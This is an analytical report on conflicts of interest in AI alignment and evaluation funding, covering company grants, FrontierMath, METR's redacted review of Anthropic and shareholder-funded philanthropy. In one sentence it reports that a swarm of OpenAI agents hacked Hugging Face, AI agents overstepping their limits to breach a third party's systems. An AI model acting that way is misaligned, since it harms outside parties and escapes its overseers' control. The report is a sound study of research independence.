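Anthropic is one of many contributors. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and xAI among the 24 organisations that had agreements with the department by early 2026. In July, the department reported more than $800 million in commitments from partners, including computing, model access, staff expertise and direct funding. In October, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) put the technology companies' support at $2.4 billion.

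Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion across 278 projects (Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). The executive order that created the Genesis Mission provided no funding, so agencies had to find it elsewhere. In November, Darío Gil, who directs the mission, rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to it (Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If agencies did move money towards projects suited to AI tools, the companies would influence more research than they pay for and gain experienced users in national laboratories.

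### Three types of public programme

Public programmes take company support mainly as cash for a public pool, as credits attached to public grants, and through bilateral agreements. Some combine these. The Alignment Project took cash from OpenAI and compute credits from Amazon Web Services, and the Genesis Mission has both bilateral agreements and a consortium that gathers contributions.

| Type | Main example | Who sets the topics | Who chooses the recipients | What the company still controls |
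|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash into a public pool | NSF and Amazon | The agency, on a subject the company agrees to support | The agency | Whether to renew, and any terms in its own agreement with recipients |
| Credits attached to public grants | NAIRR | The agency, but a company can restrict its own credits | Usually the agency | Which products researchers use, for what, and on what terms |
| Bilateral agreement | Anthropic and Australia | The company and the government, by negotiation | The company, or both together | Most of the terms, including what it shares and when |

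Cash gives a company the least control, because a researcher can spend it on a competitor's model or on no model at all. The company has the most influence before the call opens, when it can decline to support a subject, and when the money runs out. The fairness programme only partly fits this description, because Amazon paid researchers through its own agreements. A company that paid its whole contribution to the agency in advance would have no such agreements to manage. It could still decline to give again, and officials who hoped for another contribution would know that.

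Credits tie the research to the company's products even if officials choose every recipient. Researchers who use an API must accept the company's terms of service and run their experiments on its computers. The company may also retire a model before anyone has replicated the study. Open weights, such as those of Meta's Llama models, avoid most of these problems, although researchers must still follow the licence.

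Bilateral agreements give a company the most control, but they can also give a government things that the other two types rarely provide, such as access to unreleased models. An agency can't use Amazon's cash or credits for a public API to examine Anthropic's next model before its release. A government has some bargaining power as a regulator, a customer and a host for data centres. How much independence it gets depends on whether it uses that power to secure access for its researchers or to attract investment.

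## How can a company's support bias research, and what does the evidence show?

A company can have considerable influence over a research programme without changing what the researchers conclude. To find out whether conclusions do change, researchers compare company-funded studies with other studies. A statistical association between who pays for research and its conclusions is called a funding effect. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where thousands of trials address much the same question, whether a product works, and the published reports usually state who paid.

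### The funding effect in medicine and tobacco research

The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Lundh and colleagues wrote in 2017 for Cochrane, a publisher of systematic reviews of medical evidence. They gathered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Together these papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

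| Outcome that favours the sponsor | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 | Very low |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, a risk ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did. For overall conclusions, the figure would be 67. The interval for harms is so wide that we can learn almost nothing from it.

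The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks for bias and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the bias came from something those checks don't detect. It may come from the choice of comparison, since a new drug looks better when tested against a weak dose of an old one.

Part of the difference in results may arise because companies pay for trials of drugs that already look promising, which should succeed more often. But this doesn't explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed less well with their own results, as six of the papers found.

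More recent figures are consistent with this. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of 303 trials funded only by industry, and in 80% of 106 trials with mixed funding. All of these trials had some industry funding, so the comparison shows only that results favoured the sponsor more often when industry was the sole funder.

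In *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995. Two assessors judged the articles' quality without knowing who had written them or what the study's hypothesis was. Thirty-nine of the reviews concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written 29 of those.

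Barnes and Bero then controlled for quality, peer review, topic and year. Only the authors' ties still predicted a conclusion of "not harmful", with an odds ratio of 88.4. At that ratio, if a reviewer without ties had a 9% chance of reaching that conclusion, a reviewer with ties would have about a 90% chance. The sample was small, and the confidence interval runs from 16.4 to 476.5, but even at the lower end, the chance for a reviewer with ties would be about 62%.

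All these reviewers could read the same published studies. Either the industry's money affected how they weighed the evidence, or the industry sought out people who already doubted the harm. The odds ratio is consistent with either explanation.

### How honest researchers can produce a funding effect

The second explanation doesn't require any researcher to be dishonest. Suppose ten teams test AI models for deception. Five use a method that finds deception in 60% of models, and five use a stricter method that finds it in 20%. If each team does one study, about four of the ten will report deception. Now suppose a developer sincerely prefers the stricter method and pays the teams that use it for two more studies each. About six of the 20 studies will then report deception, so the share falls from 40% to 30% even though no researcher has changed a method or a result.

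The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner described this kind of industrial selection in 2017. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) cites Holman and Bruner to explain how companies can bias a whole field without fraud. Peer review offers little protection, because reviewers judge one paper at a time and each paper may be sound. But if the stricter method in the example is the better one, the developer's money has made the literature more accurate. A funding effect is a reason to look for bias, but it doesn't show which group of studies is closer to the truth.

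The medical figures do not transfer directly to alignment research. A drug trial tests the sponsor's own product, and one result would clearly favour the sponsor, whereas a theorem in complexity theory favours nobody. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* acknowledges that much less is known about basic science than about clinical trials, but calls the existing information "not reassuring".

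The result a company would want from alignment research is sometimes unclear. A finding that a model can deceive its makers might drive customers away from OpenAI, but it might also support the argument that AI is extremely powerful and that only well-funded, careful companies should build it.

A safety test of the funder's own model is the closest parallel to a drug trial. But a tobacco company could not make cigarettes safe, while an AI developer can often fix a fault that an outsider finds, so the developer has more reason to want accurate tests. That reason is weaker if the fault is very expensive to fix or casts doubt on the developer's whole approach.

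### Choice of topics

A company can bias research by influencing which questions people study, even if it doesn't influence any particular study. Court documents later showed how the tobacco industry did this. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes the Council for Tobacco Research, which the industry set up to fund independent scientists. By 1986 the council had provided more than $130 million in support, resulting in nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to research unrelated to tobacco's effects on health. Lawyers usually chose the projects, and they rejected proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous but funded research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

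Much of this research was good science, and companies later cited it in court as proof of their social responsibility. The case is extreme because the industry knew its product caused cancer and set out to create doubt.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in research on social media. They collected 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and searched public records for the authors' recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. A tie could be a grant, a job, or a paper written with a company's employee. About half of the articles had at least one author with such a tie. Ties were more common in studies of how people share misinformation, which tend to locate the problem in users, than in studies of how platforms behave, which are more likely to find fault with the product.

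Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether company support changed what scientists studied or companies supported scientists who had already chosen topics convenient to the companies. The effect on the field could be similar either way, because one topic grows faster than it otherwise would.

The evidence that company funding biases AI research in general is weaker. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) analysed 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Industry-funded papers drew on a slightly narrower range of subjects. 77% of their citations went to the ten fields they cited most, compared with 75% for papers with public or charitable funding and 72% for papers with no declared funding.

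A difference of two to five percentage points is small. Gnewuch and Ruas also describe industry-funded research as increasingly insular, because it cites other industry-funded papers more than the average paper does. But by the same measure, the other two groups of papers were even more insular. The study's data end in 2022, before most of the companies' alignment programmes began.

In alignment, the neglected topics would probably be those whose answers could harm a developer most, such as whether its main training method can ever be made safe. The Alignment Project is some evidence against such neglect, since it funds a team whose work may show that companies' safety tests are unreliable. Foundations' much larger spending also limits how much company money can skew the field's research, though it has less effect on research that needs unreleased models.

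### Choice of recipients

Companies can also affect a field by favouring certain people. In the social media study, only 21% of the 1,210 authors had a tie to one of the four companies, but those authors were involved in half of the articles. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues added up the years of support from each company, the top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total. Scientists who had published six or more of the articles almost always had a tie.

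Leading scientists also judge other people's work. About a third of the articles with an academic editor had an editor with a recent tie to a company, and none of the published articles disclosed it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimated, from the minority of peer reviewers who gave their names, that four in five articles had an author, editor or reviewer with a tie. A company that supports a few prominent scientists can therefore affect the careers of many others it has never paid.

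These figures call for some caution because a single paper written with a Google employee counts as a tie, even if no money changed hands. Companies may also seek out scientists because they are already prominent. But the public records probably miss many ties. The team checked editors' CVs and found that the public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors.

Alignment is a smaller field than social media research, so a few choices about whom to fund could matter more. Even if Anthropic or OpenAI picks the most able applicants for its own fellowship, the fellows' views may be closer to the company's than the field's are. People who think that frontier developers should not exist are unlikely to apply. But a programme that avoided everyone with a tie to an AI company would lose much of its expertise, as the Alignment Project would if it chose its advisers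 that way.

### Control of data: the FrontierMath case

FrontierMath tests mathematical ability, not alignment, but it is one of the best-documented cases of a frontier developer paying an outside organisation to build a test for its own models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, introduced it in November 2024. Models at the time could solve only about 2% of the problems.

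More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch had them sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email or put them into online editors. Many people outside Epoch assumed that AI companies would never see the problems, and some news coverage gave the same impression.

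OpenAI had commissioned the FrontierMath benchmark from Epoch AI, and Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI owned 300 problems and could see the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to a "holdout" set of 50 problems, which Epoch would keep to itself. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else, and permission to name OpenAI publicly as the sponsor.

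OpenAI gave that permission shortly before 20 December 2024, when it announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 25% on FrontierMath. The first four versions of Epoch's paper had not mentioned OpenAI. The fifth, published that day, thanked the company for its support but did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them. The blog post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* reported that Epoch had not told many of the mathematicians about OpenAI's role, even after the announcement.

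Epoch AI apologised in a reply to the post. It said that its contract had prevented it from revealing who the funder was and what the funder could see, and that it should have negotiated harder. Epoch later clarified that the contract did allow it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, without naming the company. It had told only some of them. OpenAI's terms therefore explain why the mathematicians didn't know the company's name, but not why many of them didn't know that an AI company was involved.

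There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to. Commenters on the post pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on them. A company can test each experimental version of a model on the problems and keep the changes that raise the score. Competitors without access to the problems can't do this, and the final score will overstate the model's ability.

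The holdout set gives only partial protection. Epoch was still preparing it when the dispute began, so Epoch could not yet confirm OpenAI's score independently. Fifty problems are also too few to detect a modest advantage. A model that could really solve 25% of such problems would typically score between 13% and 37% on a set that size.

Epoch AI promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish this information without being asked. It also began contacting the mathematicians individually. Epoch now lists donations of $70,000 or more on its website, including one from Coefficient Giving in March 2025 to improve FrontierMath.

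Epoch's defence of taking the money is fairly strong, since it had approached several other funders first and a test of this size was expensive. But this doesn't justify the secrecy. Some of the mathematicians might have refused to help if they had known their work would give one AI company an advantage, and they never got to make that choice.

### Control of access and publication: METR at Anthropic

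A company can also restrict research without paying for it. METR is a non-profit that tests frontier AI models. From August to October 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR took no money from Anthropic but used free tokens, mostly for data analysis.

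METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was quite uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Readers can't check most of the reasons for this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

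This concern is reasonable, because if Anthropic has found ways to make AI research much faster, publishing them could speed up the race that worries safety researchers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had already explained that some of the company's information could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. But a company that cared only about its competitive position would redact much the same material, so readers can't tell which motive mattered more.

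Cotra (2026) had argued in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, against relying on private judgements of this kind, on the grounds that the science of how people might lose control of AI is too young to have settled methods that an auditor could apply. This objection has some force here, because METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another team might have interpreted it differently, but no other team has access to it.

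METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's access also revealed a difference between what Anthropic wrote in public and in private. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the report, Anthropic said it was plausible that it had passed that point. From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

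METR's terms with Anthropic have varied. For a September summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft, and METR (2026) then approved the final text. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. By November, METR had the right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers could see how much was missing.

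### Caution about future grants, jobs and access

Researchers may also censor themselves. A professor who hopes for a grant next year can drop an awkward question before anyone at the company hears of it. This route to bias is the hardest to study because unwritten papers leave no record.

The best-known figures on how many academics in AI might have a reason to be careful come from Abdalla and Abdalla, who examined the public CVs and websites of computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Their list of 14 large technology companies included Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI.

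| Group | Funding from a listed company | No such funding | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science faculty | 77 | 72 | 118 |
| Faculty with a paper on AI ethics or fairness | 19 | 14 | 16 |

Among the faculty whose funding was known, 52% had received money from one of the companies at some point as faculty members, as had 58% of those who had written on AI ethics. If everyone with unknown funding had received none, the figures would fall to 29% and 39%. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs and support during graduate study, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers with known histories had some financial link to the companies.

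The survey covers four elite universities, which attract more company money than most, and it measures how common the funding is but not its effects. Abdalla and Abdalla infer that academics will adapt their plans to suit the companies. They think this can happen unintentionally, through repeated contact with people who see the issues in a certain way. This is plausible, but they did not measure it.

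Some funders have made their displeasure clear. Imperial Tobacco, for instance, stopped supporting an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after law students helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. A funder that does this once may not need to do it again, because other recipients will have noticed.

Alignment researchers have similar reasons to be careful. Anthropic's fellows, for example, may hope for a permanent job there. Evaluators also depend on companies for access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR can't hold Anthropic to account because the company can withdraw its access at any time. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that hosts some of them.

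Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's refusal of payment addresses financial dependence, but an organisation that needs access to Anthropic's data to do its work still depends on Anthropic to some extent.

METR's record is evidence against the strongest form of this criticism. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR criticised how Anthropic had interpreted a staff survey. Anthropic did not end the relationship, and by October it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. However, the public can see only the criticisms METR published, not any it softened or left out.

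### The UK AI Security Institute's several roles

AISI's relationship with the companies is more complicated than METR's. It tests their models, leads a fund they support, and belongs to a government that wants their help with other things. Britain signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025, both covering the use of AI in public services.

| Britain's relationship with the company | What it wants from the company | What a biased decision might look like |
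|---|---|---|
| AISI tests its models | Early access and technical help | AISI describes a fault more mildly, or publishes it later |
| AISI leads a fund that it supports | Another contribution | AISI funds fewer projects that could embarrass it |
| Ministries use its products | Reliable services on good terms | Officials discourage AISI from publishing doubts about a model that the state uses |

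None of these decisions would require AISI to publish anything false. For example, a manager might ask for one more check on a damaging result in the week a minister is due to announce a partnership. AISI's evaluators may know nothing about the grant programme, but senior officials and ministers have to consider all of these relationships at once.

The contributions to the Alignment Project are probably AISI's smallest conflict of interest. OpenAI's £5.6 million equals about 8% of AISI's annual funding, and it pays for outside researchers rather than AISI's own staff. Losing early access to OpenAI's models would hurt AISI much more, and AISI would need that access even if it had never accepted a contribution. Refusing company money would therefore remove one conflict of interest but leave the larger ones.

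AISI also has some leverage over developers. A developer that cut off a government tester after a bad result would look as if it had something to hide, and developers benefit from being able to say that AISI has tested their models. This gives AISI some protection against open retaliation, but less against its own staff's wish to keep a useful relationship friendly. No public evidence shows that AISI has softened a finding about a contributor, but such evidence would be hard to find because outsiders don't see AISI's drafts or its private exchanges with companies.

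### Measuring a funding effect in alignment research

None of these studies of AI measures a funding effect in alignment research. Gnewuch and Ruas counted papers and citations, and Abdalla and Abdalla counted sources of income. To measure a funding effect, someone would have to compare the conclusions of company-funded and independent alignment papers, as Barnes and Bero did for research on passive smoking.

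Such a study would work best for papers that ask similar questions, such as whether a given safeguard works or how often a model deceives its users. Assessors could classify each paper's conclusion without knowing who had paid for it. If the effect were as large as the one Cochrane reported for drug results, where 64% of company-funded papers were favourable compared with 50% of the others, researchers would need about 200 company-funded papers and 200 others to have a good chance of detecting it. The whole Alignment Project has 60 grants, many of them for theory.

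Undisclosed ties would make the task even harder. In the social media study, 42% of the papers that declared no competing interests had authors with ties to a company. If the same were true in alignment, many papers counted as independent would have company ties, and the apparent gap would shrink from 14 percentage points to about eight. The researchers would then need nearly 600 papers of each kind.

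They would also have to decide what counts as company support. Many alignment researchers who take no company money still use free API credits, have worked for a developer, or hope to. A researcher who tests Claude with Anthropic's credits while living on a foundation grant doesn't clearly belong to either group.

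## Does money from AI company shareholders raise the same conflict?

A researcher funded by a foundation may still depend on an AI company's success, because some foundations owe part of their wealth to AI shares. When Anthropic's value rises, its founders, employees and early investors become richer, and some of them pay for alignment research or for tests of AI models. Anthropic has no contract with the researchers and testers they fund and no right to edit their papers. But a finding that lowers Anthropic's share price also makes the donor poorer, so the donor has a financial reason to prefer findings that favor the company.

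### From shares to grants

The largest established channel is Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which provides most of the money that Coefficient Giving directs. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) put the couple's fortune at $20 billion. Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reported that Coefficient directed more than $1 billion to all its causes in 2025. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a philanthropy centre at the university, that other donors supplied over $200 million of that.

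Most of the couple's fortune comes from Facebook, but Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic. The Associated Press reported that a spokesperson told *The New York Times* the couple had moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. They have not named the non-profit. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, puts the stake at $500 million, but that figure is weakly sourced and probably old. Anthropic was worth about $60 billion in February 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and $1.5 trillion when it listed. A $500 million stake from early 2025 could therefore have grown to about $12 billion, before dilution from any new shares Anthropic issued in between.

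The OpenAI Foundation depends far more on one company than Good Ventures does. It owns about 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $220 billion if the company is worth $850 billion. The $130 million in "AI resilience" grants that it was finalising in June is about 0.06% of that stake. Under OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, the foundation also appoints the company's directors, so it is much closer to OpenAI than Good Ventures is to Anthropic.

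Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the pledge at the last private share price. At the listing price a few weeks later, it was worth $112 billion. But *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the pledges were "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled the timing or the recipients.

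About half of Anthropic's employees have pledged shares too. Anthropic adds three shares for each one from longer-serving employees and one for each from newer employees. TechCrunch estimated the employees' pledges at $23 billion and Anthropic's match at $53 billion, based on a price of $95 a share. Some of this will go into donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors can later recommend gifts to charities. American law sets no deadline for paying out the money.

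| Channel | Approximate value | Who chooses the recipients | When the money can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving | $20 billion fortune in 2025 | The couple and Coefficient's staff | Now; about $2 billion expected in 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion stake | The foundation | Now, though it has given a tiny fraction |
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion pledged, at $83 a share | Each founder | Partly from spring 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
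| Anthropic's employees | $76 billion with the match, at $95 a share | Mostly the employees | Mostly from spring 2027 |

These sums are for every cause the donors care about, including malaria and animal welfare. Nobody knows how much will go to alignment.

### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in November, raising about $93.5 billion for the company. Donors who hold its shares didn't receive that money, but they now have a public price for their shares and a date after which they can sell them. Most holders must wait up to 180 days, and the founders up to a year for some of their shares. Employees were able to sell up to $6 billion of shares in February, so some of them have cash to give now, but most of the new wealth can't reach researchers before spring.

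The listing also made changes in the value of the pledges visible. Anthropic's shares closed at $87.64 on their third day, almost a tenth below their first close. TechCrunch had estimated the employees' pledges, the match and the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund at $156 billion in total. Canelakes calculated that this total had fallen to $144 billion by the third day. The difference is about six times what Coefficient expects to give in 2026.

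In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, recorded before the listing, Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American giving, based on Nan Ransohoff's estimate. The figure assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI both go public and that donors spend a tenth of their assets each year. It would equal four or five Gates Foundations, but less than 10% of all American philanthropy.

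The spending rate is doubtful. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* predicts that the new donors will behave like earlier ones and give at a rate closer to the legal minimum. For American private foundations, that minimum is generally about 5% a year, and giving at that rate would halve Berger's figure. Donor-advised funds have no minimum. AI safety also has too few people to assess proposals, and 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money could take years to spend. Still, if only 1% of $40 billion reached alignment research, that would be $400 million a year, about eleven times the Alignment Project's whole budget.

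### The critics' case

Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the study of social media researchers' ties to companies, has made the most direct argument against treating this money as independent. In November, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published a letter on how outside evaluators should work inside frontier developers. It asked developers, among other things, to use evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman's reply, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traces the funding of the forum's members and the careers of the people behind them.

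Bak-Coleman found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support many of the evaluators. Staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, Page Hedley, who runs a forum member called Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that a few members don't fit the pattern. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid for their inspectors.

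Bak-Coleman objects to the structure and questions whether the public can be expected to trust it, but he doesn't accuse any evaluator of changing a result. He uses a test from METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in an assessment.

The oil comparison accurately describes the donors' present interests but is misleading about how they acquired them. An oil investor's charity may well have been set up to protect the oil industry. Coefficient, under its earlier name, was funding AI safety before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Shares in those companies therefore can't explain why it began doing so, though they could still affect what it funds now.

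Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. He later led the revision of Anthropic's safety policy, which recommends reviews by outside bodies with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky acknowledged a difficulty with this recommendation, writing that many Anthropic employees belong socially to the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for the non-profits that might do the reviewing.

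The United Nations has faced the same complaint over its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members and is chaired by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. In September, Byline Times reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it had assessed (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*). The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response. Tech Policy Press made the related criticism that neither the panel's preliminary report nor its organisational documents addressed its independence from industry or governments.

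The UN's acknowledgement settles whether there was a conflict, but bias is harder to show. Someone would have to find conclusions in the panel's report that favored the companies more than the evidence justified. A panel of 40 protects against bias better than a single evaluator does, because members without such ties can object to a draft, although the chairs have more influence than other members.

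### How well the replies hold up

Defenders of this funding point out that no company chooses the grants. This is true of Coefficient, and it removes several of the problems with direct company support. Anthropic can't redact a paper that Moskovitz paid for, or cut off a laboratory's grant after a bad result. This defense is weaker for the OpenAI Foundation, whose directors are responsible for the charity and also for controlling the company that makes up most of its wealth.

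But a donor can share a company's interests without taking orders from it. At the listing price, each Anthropic founder held shares worth about $20 billion on average. A finding that lowered the share price by 1% would cost a founder $200 million, most of it already pledged to charity. The researcher who made the finding would have far less at stake, because even if their funder held 60% of its assets in Anthropic shares, its budget would shrink by only 0.6%, or $6,000 on a $1 million grant. Any bias is therefore more likely to come from donors' choices about whom to fund than from researchers' worries about the share price.

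Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. She has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient could also have refused because it thought the campaign ineffective, so this case alone doesn't settle the question. The evidence would be stronger if Coefficient regularly turned down proposals that would hurt Anthropic while funding equally strong ones that would hurt only Anthropic's competitors. Nobody has published such a comparison.

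Donors could also favour Anthropic for reasons other than money. Many agree with its employees that careful companies should be at the frontier, and even if they owned no shares, they would fund people who share that view. Coefficient has admitted that it holds "a concentrated share" of AI safety funding and has asked other funders to correct its blind spots, which new donors won't do if they give their money to Coefficient to distribute.

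Another reply is that charitable vehicles now hold some of the stakes, including Moskovitz and Tuna's. Bak-Coleman expected this answer and considered it beside the point. That is a little harsh, because giving up $12 billion, or even $500 million, is a real sacrifice, and the couple can no longer get richer from Anthropic's success. But their non-profit can, and as long as it holds the shares, a donor who wants to pay for vaccines has a sincere and unselfish reason to want them to rise.

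Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* also doesn't cover the effect of Anthropic's share price on how much Coefficient has to give. It requires staff who assess grants to disclose close relationships and financial interests, and they may have to step aside. It defines a conflict as one between an individual's private interests and their duties at Coefficient, so it would cover a grant officer married to an Anthropic employee.

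Defenders also say that many recipients criticise the companies. METR is a poor example because it refuses donations from AI companies and their executives. *Transformer*, whose main funder is Coefficient, is a better one. It printed Elmore's accusation, along with warnings that Anthropic's wealth could make the field think alike. This is reasonable evidence that Coefficient tolerates criticism, at least from journalists.

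Redwood Research's case is more complicated. Redwood is a non-profit that works on keeping control of AI systems that may be misaligned, and Coefficient gave it $36 million in November 2025. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside groups to analyse the breach.

Coefficient's main donors had invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, so a lenient report on OpenAI probably wasn't in their financial interest. A harsh one might have helped their investment, unless it frightened investors away from AI altogether. A more ordinary conflict is that OpenAI chose Redwood to investigate it and could choose someone else next time. That conflict would exist even if a government had funded Redwood. The large grant may even have reduced it, since an organisation with $36 million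 from elsewhere can more easily risk offending OpenAI.

Berger argues in defence that organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He told Smith that governments' AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves. If he is right, the alternative in July to a somewhat conflicted investigator was probably a much less capable one, or none.

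### When the shares fall

Even an unbiased funder can run out of money. Stan (2026) wrote in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that the amount of scrutiny depends on what the companies are worth. This is dependence rather than bias, because the effect is the same whatever the researchers conclude.

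Suppose a funder has $10 billion, 60% of it in AI shares. If the shares fall by 80%, that $6 billion becomes $1.2 billion. With its $4 billion in other assets, the funder has $5.2 billion left, a fall of 48%. If it gives away a tenth of its assets each year, it would have to cut its annual grants from $1 billion to $520 million. If it kept giving $1 billion a year, it would run out of money in a little over five years, ignoring investment returns.

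| Share of assets in AI companies | Loss if AI shares fall 50% | Loss if AI shares fall 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 16% |
| 60% | 30% | 48% |
| 100% | 50% | 80% |

The OpenAI Foundation is near the bottom row. Good Ventures is probably between the first two rows, but any Meta shares it still relies on could also lose value, since Meta has invested heavily in AI.

In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and with it the Future Fund, which had promised grants to many organisations close to effective altruism. Some lost money they had counted on, and some had to return grants. One charity director told the Associated Press that effective altruists have since learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Having several funders helps a laboratory if one of them fails, but not if they all own AI shares and share prices fall. They would then all cut their budgets in the same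 year, and AI companies might cut their own research programmes at the same time.

A fall in AI shares would do less damage than the FTX collapse in one respect. Creditors could reclaim FTX's donations because the money came from fraud, but charities would keep donations of honestly earned Anthropic shares, as Transformer noted. A laboratory would therefore lose only what donors had promised but not yet given.

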